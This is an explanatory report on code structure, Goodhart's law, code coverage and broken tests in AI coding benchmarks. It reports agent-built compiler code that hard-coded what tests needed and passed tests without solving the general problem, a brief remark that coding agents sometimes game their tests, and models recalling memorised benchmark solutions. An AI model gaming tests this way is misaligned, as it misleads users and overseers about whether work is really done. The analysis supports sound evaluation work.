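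Other research is inconclusive. One experiment in Sjøberg and colleagues' review found that God Classes and overlong methods did no harm separately, but together they slowed people down and led to more wrong answers about the code. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, reports that design-level smells are linked fairly consistently to faults but inconsistently to directly measured effort.

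Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI help is harder for other people to change. Participants first added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who extended them without AI. The two stages had 151 participants in total, 95 percent of them professional developers.

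Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI help, compared with 173 minutes for code written without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The extended code was of almost identical quality, scoring 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10 on CodeScene's CodeHealth metric. The experiment found no sign that AI help makes code harder to maintain, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. It also took place in late 2024, when people mostly used assistants to complete or suggest code. No participant handed the entire task to an agent, so a person had usually guided the work.

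### The C compiler that Claude agents built

Agents had far more freedom in a project that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). He had 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini wrote no compiler code himself and spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that the agents used to judge their progress.

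The result was impressive by the standard of those tests. The compiler passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, the database programs SQLite and Postgres, and the video game Doom. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Its own tools for the last stages of building a program had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

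Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the design in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He compares the compiler to a competent textbook implementation that a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, but he thinks several choices were made to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. The faults he lists, quoted in skybrian-links' *The Claude C compiler* (2026), include a "toy" code generator and an optimiser that reads the finished low-level code back in as text instead of working on the compiler's internal form of the program, as is normal. The compiler also seemed unable to read the standard files that C programs depend on, so the agents had hard-coded what the tests needed.

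This last reason is why Lattner expected the compiler to do badly outside its test suite. Early users found some evidence that it did. According to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the simple example program in the compiler's instructions failed on new installations of two popular versions of Linux because the compiler didn't look in the right place for two standard files.

Another compiler specialist, who read the code for a few hours, judged its structure more favourably. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) calls the code "surprisingly well written/organised". But he found that the compiler accepts many programs that the C standard requires it to reject, such as those declaring the same variable twice. A test suite of valid programs can't reveal this. He also found code for a standard optimisation that didn't optimise anything in the few tests he tried,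 so anyone who only read that code would think the compiler had the feature.

The compiler's pass rate doesn't measure how fast the programs it produces run. A test published on harshanu.space compared SQLite built with the compiler and with GCC, running the same 42 database operations on each build. All the results were correct, but the compiler's build took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for GCC with its optimisations switched off, a slowdown of 737 times.

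Nearly all of that time went on a single query, which took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without it, the slowdown would be roughly 10 to 15 times. harshanu.space attributes the slow query to small delays that compound over a billion steps, but making every step ten times slower would only make the whole query ten times slower. GCC's version also could not have carried out a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. It seems more likely that the two copies of SQLite used different methods to reach the same answer, in which case the compiler may have introduced an error that comparing results would not detect.

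Results on other programs were less extreme. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* tested a program that simulates a simple theoretical computer. The Claude compiler's version was 12 percent faster than GCC's unoptimised version and 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised one. *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, reports an average performance loss of more than 70 percent compared with GCC on eight programs from a standard industry benchmark. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* shows part of the reason. Before adding two numbers that are already in the processor's fast storage, the compiled code copies both to slower memory and loads them back.

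Slow output is a fault in what the compiler does, so it isn't direct evidence of poor design. The best evidence about design is that Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations and only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked. This happened even though one agent had the job of merging duplicate code and another had the job of improving the structure. One would expect this if Lattner is right about the structure, but it could also mean that a program of this size was too much for the model.

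Trying the same changes with a stronger model might distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since Opus 4.6, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Carlini's experience suggests that such limits change quickly from one model to the next. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, while Opus 4.5 could produce one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

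### When only agents maintain the code

If agents will do all the maintenance, some traditional reasons for good structure become weaker. Parnas counted modules because people had to edit them, but an agent can edit five modules in minutes. Agents can also repair structure on request. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) repeatedly asked Codex and Claude Code to improve existing code. Most of the gain in structural scores came from the first request. Later rounds added code and made its parts more dependent on one another without improving the scores. A single request may therefore remove much of a program's technical debt, at least as SonarQube measures it.

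A more radical possibility is that nobody will maintain code at all. In *Djinnlang* (2026), a person writes an exact specification, and a model writes the program together with a proof that it meets the specification. To change the program, the person edits the specification and the model rewrites the code. GPT-6 Astra produced three programs in 33 minutes for an estimated 47 dollars, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and cost 1,026 dollars. From the same 70-line specification for a sudoku solver, one model first wrote 76 lines of code and the other 303, but someone who trusts the proofs has little reason to care which program is tidier.

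These were small programs with unusually clear requirements. A large system's specification would run to thousands of lines that people would have to understand and change, so the specification, rather than the code, would need to be well structured. An owner who wanted to change a discount threshold would still prefer a specification that stated it once. Regenerating the code could also change behaviour that nobody had specified but customers relied on.

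There is evidence that structure still matters when agents work on existing code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) splits programming tasks into two steps, so that an agent has to build on either a person's or an agent's solution to the first. Agents more often did worse when they built on agents' code, with gaps of up to 13.1 percent in the share of tasks they solved. Such failures would cost money even if an agent's time were free. The benchmark SlopCodeBench addresses a similar concern by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs.

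Structure also affects what agents cost to run. Companies pay for models by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. In a study of 465 pull requests by agents, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that agents used more tokens to review code with low CodeHealth scores. But the extra token use was associated with large files whose parts had little to do with one another, so length may again explain much of it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) suggests that the surrounding structure affects token use by changing how much agents reread code, though the experiments used only one model.

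It is less clear whether this penalty will last. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) found that medium-sized models broke programs significantly less often when they refactored code with good CodeHealth scores. For the agent Claude Code, there was no significant difference. Better agents may be able to cope with bad structure, but Claude Code also made more cautious changes, which are less likely to break code of any quality. Lattner expects the penalty to grow. He argues that AI "amplifies structure", so that well-organised systems become much easier to extend while poorly organised ones become confusing faster than before. Both views could be right if agents get better at making each change and companies respond by asking for many more changes.

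Part of the dispute is about who the intended maintainers are, which ISO/IEC 25010 leaves to the evaluator. If a company intends only agents to change a program, its maintainability depends on how cheaply and reliably they can do so, and code that people can't understand could still be maintainable. Most companies can't yet commit to that, because a person has to take responsibility for the program when the agents get stuck, as they did on Carlini's compiler. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* warns against designing quality metrics only to minimise agents' token costs, since such metrics could stop reflecting what helps the people who are still responsible for the code.

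## Goodhart's law: how a measure fails when it becomes a target

When developers write code to raise a structural score, the score may stop reflecting what they chose it to measure. Central bankers had a similar problem with the money supply in the 1970s, and Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who joked about it.

### From monetary policy to university audits

By 1975, central banks had begun to set targets for the growth of the money supply, which had seemed to move predictably with the rest of the economy. That year Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, presented a paper on Britain's experience at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

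In a recollection reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart says he meant the law as a humorous, throwaway line. He had expected some economic relationships to weaken after the oil shock and the sharp inflation of 1973–74, but he found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures central banks had chosen as targets. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

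At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, proposed a similar law. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. The last part goes beyond Goodhart's remark, because it covers damage to the work as well as to the measure. In Texarkana, for example, schools paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. The scores stopped showing what the pupils knew, and the lessons got worse. Campbell still thought such tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence.

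The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discussed the spread of audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is easier to remember than Goodhart's or Campbell's version, but it makes a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse, and Campbell that the pressure on a measure grows with its use. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence implies that every measure fails as soon as anyone aims at it.

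### Three faults in a count of open bugs

Suppose a company wants reliable software and tells its programmers to reduce the number of open reports in its bug tracker, a list of known faults. This number can mislead the company in three ways.

The number of problems in a company's tracker may never have measured reliability. If customers report problems by phone and nobody enters them in the tracker, the list is short only because nobody keeps it up to date. This is a failure of construct validity, and it would exist even if the company had never set a target.

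The bug count may also have tracked reliability until it became a target. Programmers who honestly want to shorten the list will correct twenty misspelt labels in a day before they spend a month on the fault that occasionally loses an order. They are fixing real bugs, but the list shrinks much faster than the program improves. In *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, Hillel Wayne argues that pursuing a metric far enough becomes harmful even when people are completely honest. He has seen programmers fix bugs in ways that made a system less reliable but added nothing to the tracker.

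Finally, programmers may game the count by closing reports of bugs they haven't fixed.

The company needs to know which of these has happened, because the remedies differ. It can start by comparing the bug counts from before the target with the failures customers experienced in the same period. If the two were unrelated then, it needs a different metric. If they stopped being related only after the target was set, it should look at how the programmers shortened the list. Stricter rules for closing reports would stop the false closures, but they wouldn't get anyone to work on the lost orders.

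### Why the top scorer disappoints

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine someone who cares about a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and who accepts whatever scores above some threshold on the proxy. They describe four ways this can go wrong: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Anyone who selects for a high score therefore selects partly for quality and partly for random error that raised the score.

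Suppose that the true quality of programs has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The error in measuring it also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, is independent of quality and follows the same bell curve. A program's score is the sum of the two. If a program scores 3, its quality and its error add up to 3, and neither is likely to account for more of the total than the other. Its expected quality is therefore 1.5. The general formula, for bell curves with a mean of 0, is

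expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error),

which gives 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5.

If a company scores 100 such programs and buys the one with the highest score, that score will average about 3.55, but the program's quality will average only about 1.77. The company will probably be disappointed, though nobody cheated and no measurement was biased. It still does much better than it would by picking a program at random, which gives an expected quality of 0. A benchmark result overstates quality in the same way when a developer tests 100 versions of a coding agent and publishes only the best result.

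*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can be applied. The formula above does this by combining the score with what is known about programs in general. But Manheim and Garrabrant say that this variant can't be avoided. Both are right. The company can correct its estimate of the winner's quality, but it can't identify which of the 100 programs is really the best. That program's quality would be about 2.51 on average.

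The correction can also change which program the company should buy. Suppose program X scores 3 on a test with an error variance of 1, while program Y scores 2 on a more thorough test with an error variance of 0.25. X's expected quality is 1.5 and Y's is 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so Y is the better choice despite its lower score.

### When people push the measure too far

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Function length is a plausible example. Very long functions are hard to read, but Wayne points out that too many small ones can obscure how the whole program works.

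In an invented example, a program has 600 lines. A reader loses one minute for every five lines in the average function, because long functions are hard to follow, and another 12 seconds finding each function.

| Lines per function | Minutes lost to long functions | Minutes lost finding functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 0.6 | 40.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
| 25 | 5 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
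| 3 | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 |

A company whose functions have all been 50 to 200 lines long will see in its data that shorter functions are better. If it then sets a target of three lines, its code will be no better than it was when the functions were long.

Here the company's picture of the relationship was too simple from the beginning. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes beyond some point, such as when the wind is too strong for the instrument that measures it. Something similar happens if a monitoring tool records how long pages take to load but leaves out pages that never load. On a busy day, the average rises as pages load more slowly. When the server is overwhelmed, the slowest pages never load, so the tool leaves them out and the average may fall.

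### When intervening breaks the link

The causal variant arises when someone acts on the system to raise the proxy and this changes the proxy's relationship with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from training language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are usually long. If training comes to favour length, the model's answers get longer without getting better.

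The number of comments in code, the notes that programmers write for other programmers, could fail as a measure of quality in the same way. Careful programmers may write both better code and more comments, so a buyer who knows nothing else about two existing programs might reasonably prefer the one with more comments. But if a manager orders everyone to comment on every function, the same programmers write more comments without becoming more careful, so the order is a poor way to improve the code.

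The adversarial variant involves someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A software company that pays testers for each bug they find has a similar problem if a tester and a programmer agree to plant bugs and share the bonus.

A supplier may game a measure even without being offered a reward for it. If the supplier knows that a buyer rejects programs with a poor SonarQube rating, it can tidy the files that the tool scans and move the worst code into a folder that the tool skips. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but coding agents now sometimes game their tests.

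### Code coverage

Code coverage has been through most of these difficulties, and researchers have studied it more thoroughly than most software metrics. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, give the two usual formulas:

line coverage = lines that the tests run / all lines that can run × 100%

branch coverage = outcomes of decisions that the tests produce / all possible outcomes × 100%

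The web shop's discount rule might look like this.

> 1. Add up the items.
> 2. If the sum is 100 or more,
> 3. take off 10 percent.
> 4. Add the delivery charge.
> 5. Report the total.

A test with a basket of 200 euros runs all five lines, so line coverage is 100 percent. Branch coverage is only 50 percent, because the decision in line 2 has two possible outcomes and the test produces only one. A second test, with a basket of 50 euros, brings branch coverage to 100 percent.

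The two tests can get these scores without checking anything. If the programmer leaves out the comparison between the shop's total and the correct one, the tests will pass as long as the program doesn't crash, even if line 3 takes off 90 percent. Even with the comparison, both tests will still pass if someone changes "100 or more" to "more than 100", because neither basket costs exactly 100 euros. Coverage also can't show that the rule for vouchers is missing, because it has no lines for the tests to run.

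Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether coverage is still a useful sign of good tests, using five large Java programs. For each program, they built 1,000 test suites of each size by drawing at random from the developers' tests, which gave 31,000 suites in total. They used mutation testing to measure how well each suite detected faults. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small change such as replacing "at least" with "more than". The suite's mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one of its tests fail.

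Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how similarly coverage and mutation score ranked the test suites, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When they compared suites of different sizes, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the five programs, but larger suites tend to have higher coverage and also detect more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was generally moderate, and for Joda Time, a program that handles dates, it fell to about zero. They concluded that low coverage may indicate inadequate testing, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests are effective, so companies shouldn't use it as a target.

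They also calculated a second score, which counts only the mutants in lines that a suite runs. Its correlation with coverage was generally low among suites of equal size. This is limited evidence against coverage, because a suite with high coverage can detect faults in more places and the second score doesn't count that advantage. The result does show that coverage is a poor indicator of how thoroughly the tests check the lines they run.

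*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014), presented at the same conference, reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared test suites across many open-source projects instead of many suites for one project. The paper argued that this is closer to what developers do, since a developer usually has a single suite and wants to know how good it is. In the paper's data, the share of statements that a suite ran was the best predictor of its mutation score.

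Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes from the 2014 study, tried to resolve the conflict in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They object that developers don't write tests by drawing a fixed number at random. A developer who tries to cover more code will write more tests, so holding the number of tests constant removes part of the effect of aiming at coverage.

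They also object on statistical grounds to studies that record only whether a suite detects one fault. In one case, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect the fault. A suite with a tenth of the tests has a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9 percent, of missing all 23. Since about 91 percent of such suites detect the fault, there is little variation for any metric to predict, and even a perfect one could reach a correlation of only about 0.56. This is a serious problem for a later study of mutation scores and real faults, but less so for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who recorded the share of many mutants that each suite detected.

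Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic experiment with 231 real faults. They added developers' tests to a suite one at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage, and compared the result with a suite of the same number of random tests. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. Choosing tests by mutation score was no better than choosing them by coverage until coverage reached its maximum, but it still helped after that because some mutants remained undetected. The best procedure was to choose tests that increased coverage first, and then tests that detected more mutants.

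Coverage was a target in this experiment and remained useful, probably because the developers had already written all the tests, most of which presumably checked something. Chen and colleagues' procedure could not raise coverage by adding tests that check nothing, which a programmer under pressure to reach 90 percent coverage could do.

### Coverage of tests written by AI

People often judge tests written by language models by their coverage. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code, each with a faulty and a repaired version. When the models worked from the repaired code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The number of tests made little difference. But among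 suites by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2, so coverage was more useful for comparing models than for deciding which of one model's suites to trust.

When the models worked from the faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to finding the bug in every comparison. For example, one function was supposed to treat two texts as equal if they contained the same characters, but the faulty version treated two copies of "abc" as different if the program stored them in different ways. A model that read this version treated the mistake as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required the two copies to be different. The test adds to coverage because it runs the faulty line, but it passes because of the bug.

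*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) made coverage a target by having a small model add tests for code that earlier tests had missed. On two collections of faulty programs, the new tests detected only 18.2 and 23.5 percent of the faults. They triggered about three times as many but accepted the wrong results. When the model instead aimed to cover the requirements in the original request, its tests found 31 and 28 faults that the coverage-guided tests missed, while the coverage-guided tests found 4 and 5 that the requirement-guided tests missed.

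Coverage can also stop being informative because every test suite scores near the maximum. Al-Ahmad and colleagues had ten configurations of recent models write tests for 100 Python classes, using four prompts. Coverage was at or near its ceiling for every combination of model and prompt, while mutation scores ranged from about 90 to 96 percent. The classes were small, and coverage may still separate good suites from bad ones on large programs.

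### Lines, AI's share of the code and tokens

Output is an even weaker proxy for quality. Manheim (2020) remarks in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that it is easier to count the lines a programmer writes than to judge how well the code performs. The count is repeatable, but it favours the web shop's repetitive version B, which has more lines than version A. A programmer who rewrites B as A improves the program but adds a negative number of lines to that day's count.

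Campbell describes how Soviet factories responded to similar targets. Nail factories judged by the weight of their products made the largest nails, and those judged by the number made the smallest. Programmers judged by lines of code can copy code, and those judged by the number of changes can split one change into five.

AI has made such counts much larger and no easier to interpret. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026) reports figures from an October 2026 securities filing by Anthropic. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing code line by line.

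These figures are good evidence that Anthropic's engineers work very differently from how they did two years earlier. Claude's code is also unlikely to be useless, since a company that depends on its software would hardly accept so much of it if it were. But the figures don't measure how often the code is wrong, how hard it will be to change or how much of it anyone needed. They also don't show that each engineer achieves 45 times as much, because models may write longer code than people do for the same task, and engineers may now ask for tools and experiments that weren't worth anyone's time before.

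The percentage can also rise without the model doing any more work. Suppose a model writes 900 lines for every 100 that people write, a share of 90 percent. If the model starts to use twice as many lines for the same work, its share rises to 1,800 out of 1,900, or about 95 percent. The share would also rise if people left the difficult parts unwritten.

A company that wanted to learn about the quality of its code could record what happened to the code afterwards, including how many contributions engineers had to undo, how many caused failures for users and how long later changes took. Google's count of emergency releases was a measure of this kind.

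Token use is an even more indirect measure, because it shows what a company puts in rather than what it gets out. It is useful for budgeting or checking whether employees use a tool at all. Higher token use may even indicate worse code, since agents used more tokens to review code with poor CodeHealth scores. If a manager ranked programmers by token use, any of them could move up by having an agent reread the repository overnight.

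### Measures that survive being targeted

Some targets work because the measure is almost the same as the goal, as when the owner of the web shop wants the nightly invoices to finish sooner and sets a target for how long they take. Formal work on Goodhart's law helps to explain when a less direct proxy will remain useful.

A high score remains a useful guide to quality only if very large errors are rare enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse a model in which the score is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. When the goal and the error have equal variances, the score exaggerates quality, but half of every additional point reflects real quality, however high the score goes.

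If very large errors are more common than very high quality, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, among the top scores, a higher score can mean lower expected quality. Suppose quality still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the likelihood of an error falls only with the cube of its size. A program with a large score then has an expected quality of roughly 3 divided by the score, which is 0.3 for a score of 10 and 0.03 for a score of 100. This happens because programs with fairly high scores probably needed some real quality to reach them, while the very highest scores came from errors so large that quality hardly mattered.

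A program that stops immediately because it can't find its data may get the best time in a speed test. An evaluator can guard against this by requiring correct results before considering the time, and by checking the most unusual scores by hand.

Another condition is moderation. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical results avoid the extremal problem, which appears when people optimise too hard. In the function-length example, a target of 25 lines would have helped the programmers. The company could have found this by shortening its functions gradually while still measuring how long people took to read them.

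A proxy is safer if every practical way to improve it also improves the goal. Coverage met this condition fairly well when Chen and colleagues could add only tests that developers had written, but it doesn't when a programmer can add tests that check nothing. Requiring a high mutation score as well would rule out most empty tests, because a test that checks nothing detects only the mutants that crash or never finish. It wouldn't help when a model mistakes a bug for the intended behaviour, because the model's tests would pass with the bug and fail once it was fixed.

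If people have reason to exploit the gap between measure and goal, the company has to make this difficult. Manheim suggests keeping the metric secret, choosing cases at random, using several metrics or deciding on the metric only afterwards. However, people may consider a secret or retrospective standard unfair. Wayne is sceptical about combining metrics, because a weighted sum such as 0.7X + 0.3Y is just another metric that people can aim at. He has also seen teams refuse to improve either part for fear of harming the other. He concludes that engineers should use their best judgement, but admits that this is hardly actionable advice.

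Gilb argues that anything people need to quantify can be measured in some way that is better than not measuring it. This is compatible with Manheim's view that a metric based on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing, because Gilb claims only that a useful measure exists, not that every measure is useful. He need not object if a company stops using lines of code as a metric because it rewards copying, provided the company looks for a better one.

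His own example goal, that a top manager should learn to get a report within 5 minutes, meets the conditions above quite well. The surest way to reach it is to make the program easier to learn. A supplier could cheat by choosing managers who had used a similar program, or by coaching them beforehand, but the buyer can prevent this by picking the managers at random on the day.

Gilb's view is also more attractive because a company that stops counting must still decide which programs to buy and which programmers to promote, and it would then rely on someone's impression. That impression is also a proxy, and people can improve it by sounding confident in meetings. An impression is harder to check than a count, so the company may take longer to notice when the impression is wrong.

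## What a passed test suite shows about AI-written code

A company choosing a coding agent can compare benchmark scores instead of relying on impressions. Most of these scores give the share of tasks in which the agent's code passed every hidden test. Whether that is close to the share the agent actually solved depends on the tests. For the best-known benchmarks, programmers wrote the tests for purposes other than grading.

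### How a merged pull request becomes a graded task

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro follow the design of the original SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its makers looked for merged pull requests that had resolved an issue and added or changed tests. They used the changes to the program as the reference solution and the changes to the tests as hidden tests. Then they ran the tests with and without the reference solution to find which ones failed without it and passed with it, and which ones passed either way.

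The agent's instructions are an issue that somebody wrote before anyone had settled on a solution, but the programmer wrote the tests after choosing one. In between, the maintainers may have had a long discussion that the agent never sees.

OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted an option called "copy" but ignored it. The maintainers could have made the option work, but decided to phase it out and agreed on the wording of a warning. The hidden test requires that exact warning. An agent will fail if it makes the option work, or if it guesses the maintainers' decision but words the warning differently.

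This test was good for scikit-learn, whose maintainers wanted to confirm that their warning appeared. It is a poor general standard because it accepts only one of several reasonable answers. The agent can write code that meets the specification it received but not a more detailed one that developed in the discussion.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 61.1 percent of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3 percent for vague descriptions. In all, 68.3 percent failed the screening, though OpenAI thought the screening was probably too strict.

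*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a different remedy. In SWE-Bench Pro, people wrote requirements and a list of interfaces to supplement each task's problem statement. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories, and the solutions often span several files.

### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

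Reviewers found material flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks they examined. In 35.5 percent of all the tasks, the tests were too strict because they required details of the original solution that a correct program didn't need. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. A further 5.1 percent had other flaws.

One of the overly strict tasks comes from pylint, a project that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes. The issue asks for the diagrams to use type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The original programmer put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. If an agent solves the problem with a function called something else, Python reports an error when it loads the test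 file, before any test can check the diagrams.

A task from the mathematics library sympy includes tests for fixes that its description doesn't mention. The original pull request fixed three separate issues in one function, but the description covers only the last. OpenAI often saw models fix the described issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500. Even that is well above the 5 to 10 percent that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, partly because people had already screened the tasks. It is also enough to explain why progress had slowed, since a score of 80.9 percent leaves about 95 failures, and flawed tests could have caused most of them.

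Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, later checked all 500 tasks by giving two AI models each task's description and tests and asking whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. Both models answered no for 23 percent of the tasks. On tasks whose status was already known, the method caught 89 percent of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the sound ones. These were fairly clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

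### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

A model should fail a task that requires a name nobody could guess. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model noted that such a parameter was perhaps added "around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. It had apparently learned about the change from its training data. This problem, called contamination, is hard to avoid when both the tasks and their solutions are public.

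OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the reference solution and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A separate AI judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one task's description and solution from only the task's ID number.

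This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much remembering them raised the scores, because a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out. Memory probably matters most when the tests are too strict, since a model that recalls the name `get_annotation` will pass, while an equally capable model that invents its own name will fail. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, and gave the same explanation.

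Other companies have noticed the same problem. According to Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Anthropic said in a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation checks had flagged some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra objects that the companies keep publishing the scores anyway.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its lenient tests

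The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, an independent reviewer published an audit of the benchmark and urged people not to switch to it. The reviewer had analysed 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address, so they never checked the new feature.

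The same reviewer found a task whose tests required the wrong answer. Flipt, a program for switching features of other programs on and off, had an operator called "is not one of". Its programmers had accidentally made this operator work the same way as "is one of", and their tests contained the same mistake. One test passes only if the operator returns "false" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, though 3 is not in that list. The project later corrected the error, but the benchmark still used the old tests, so an agent could pass only by getting the operator wrong.

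In July, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and classed 249 (34.1 percent) as broken. The estimate of about 30 percent that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation came from these two reviews.

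The faults could make a test reject correct code or accept incorrect code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review.

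### Why auditors find opposite errors

The same test suite can both reject correct code (a false rejection) and accept incorrect code (a false pass). Suppose a hidden test for the web shop's discount requires a function called `apply_discount` and checks only a 200-euro basket. It would reject correct code that uses another function name, and accept code that wrongly gives no discount at exactly 100 euros.

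The errors an auditor finds depend largely on which tasks she examines. OpenAI's first audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to leave out tasks whose tests accept almost anything, since o3 would usually pass those. The reviewer who drew 100 tasks at random and compared their tests with their descriptions was much more likely to notice what the tests left out.

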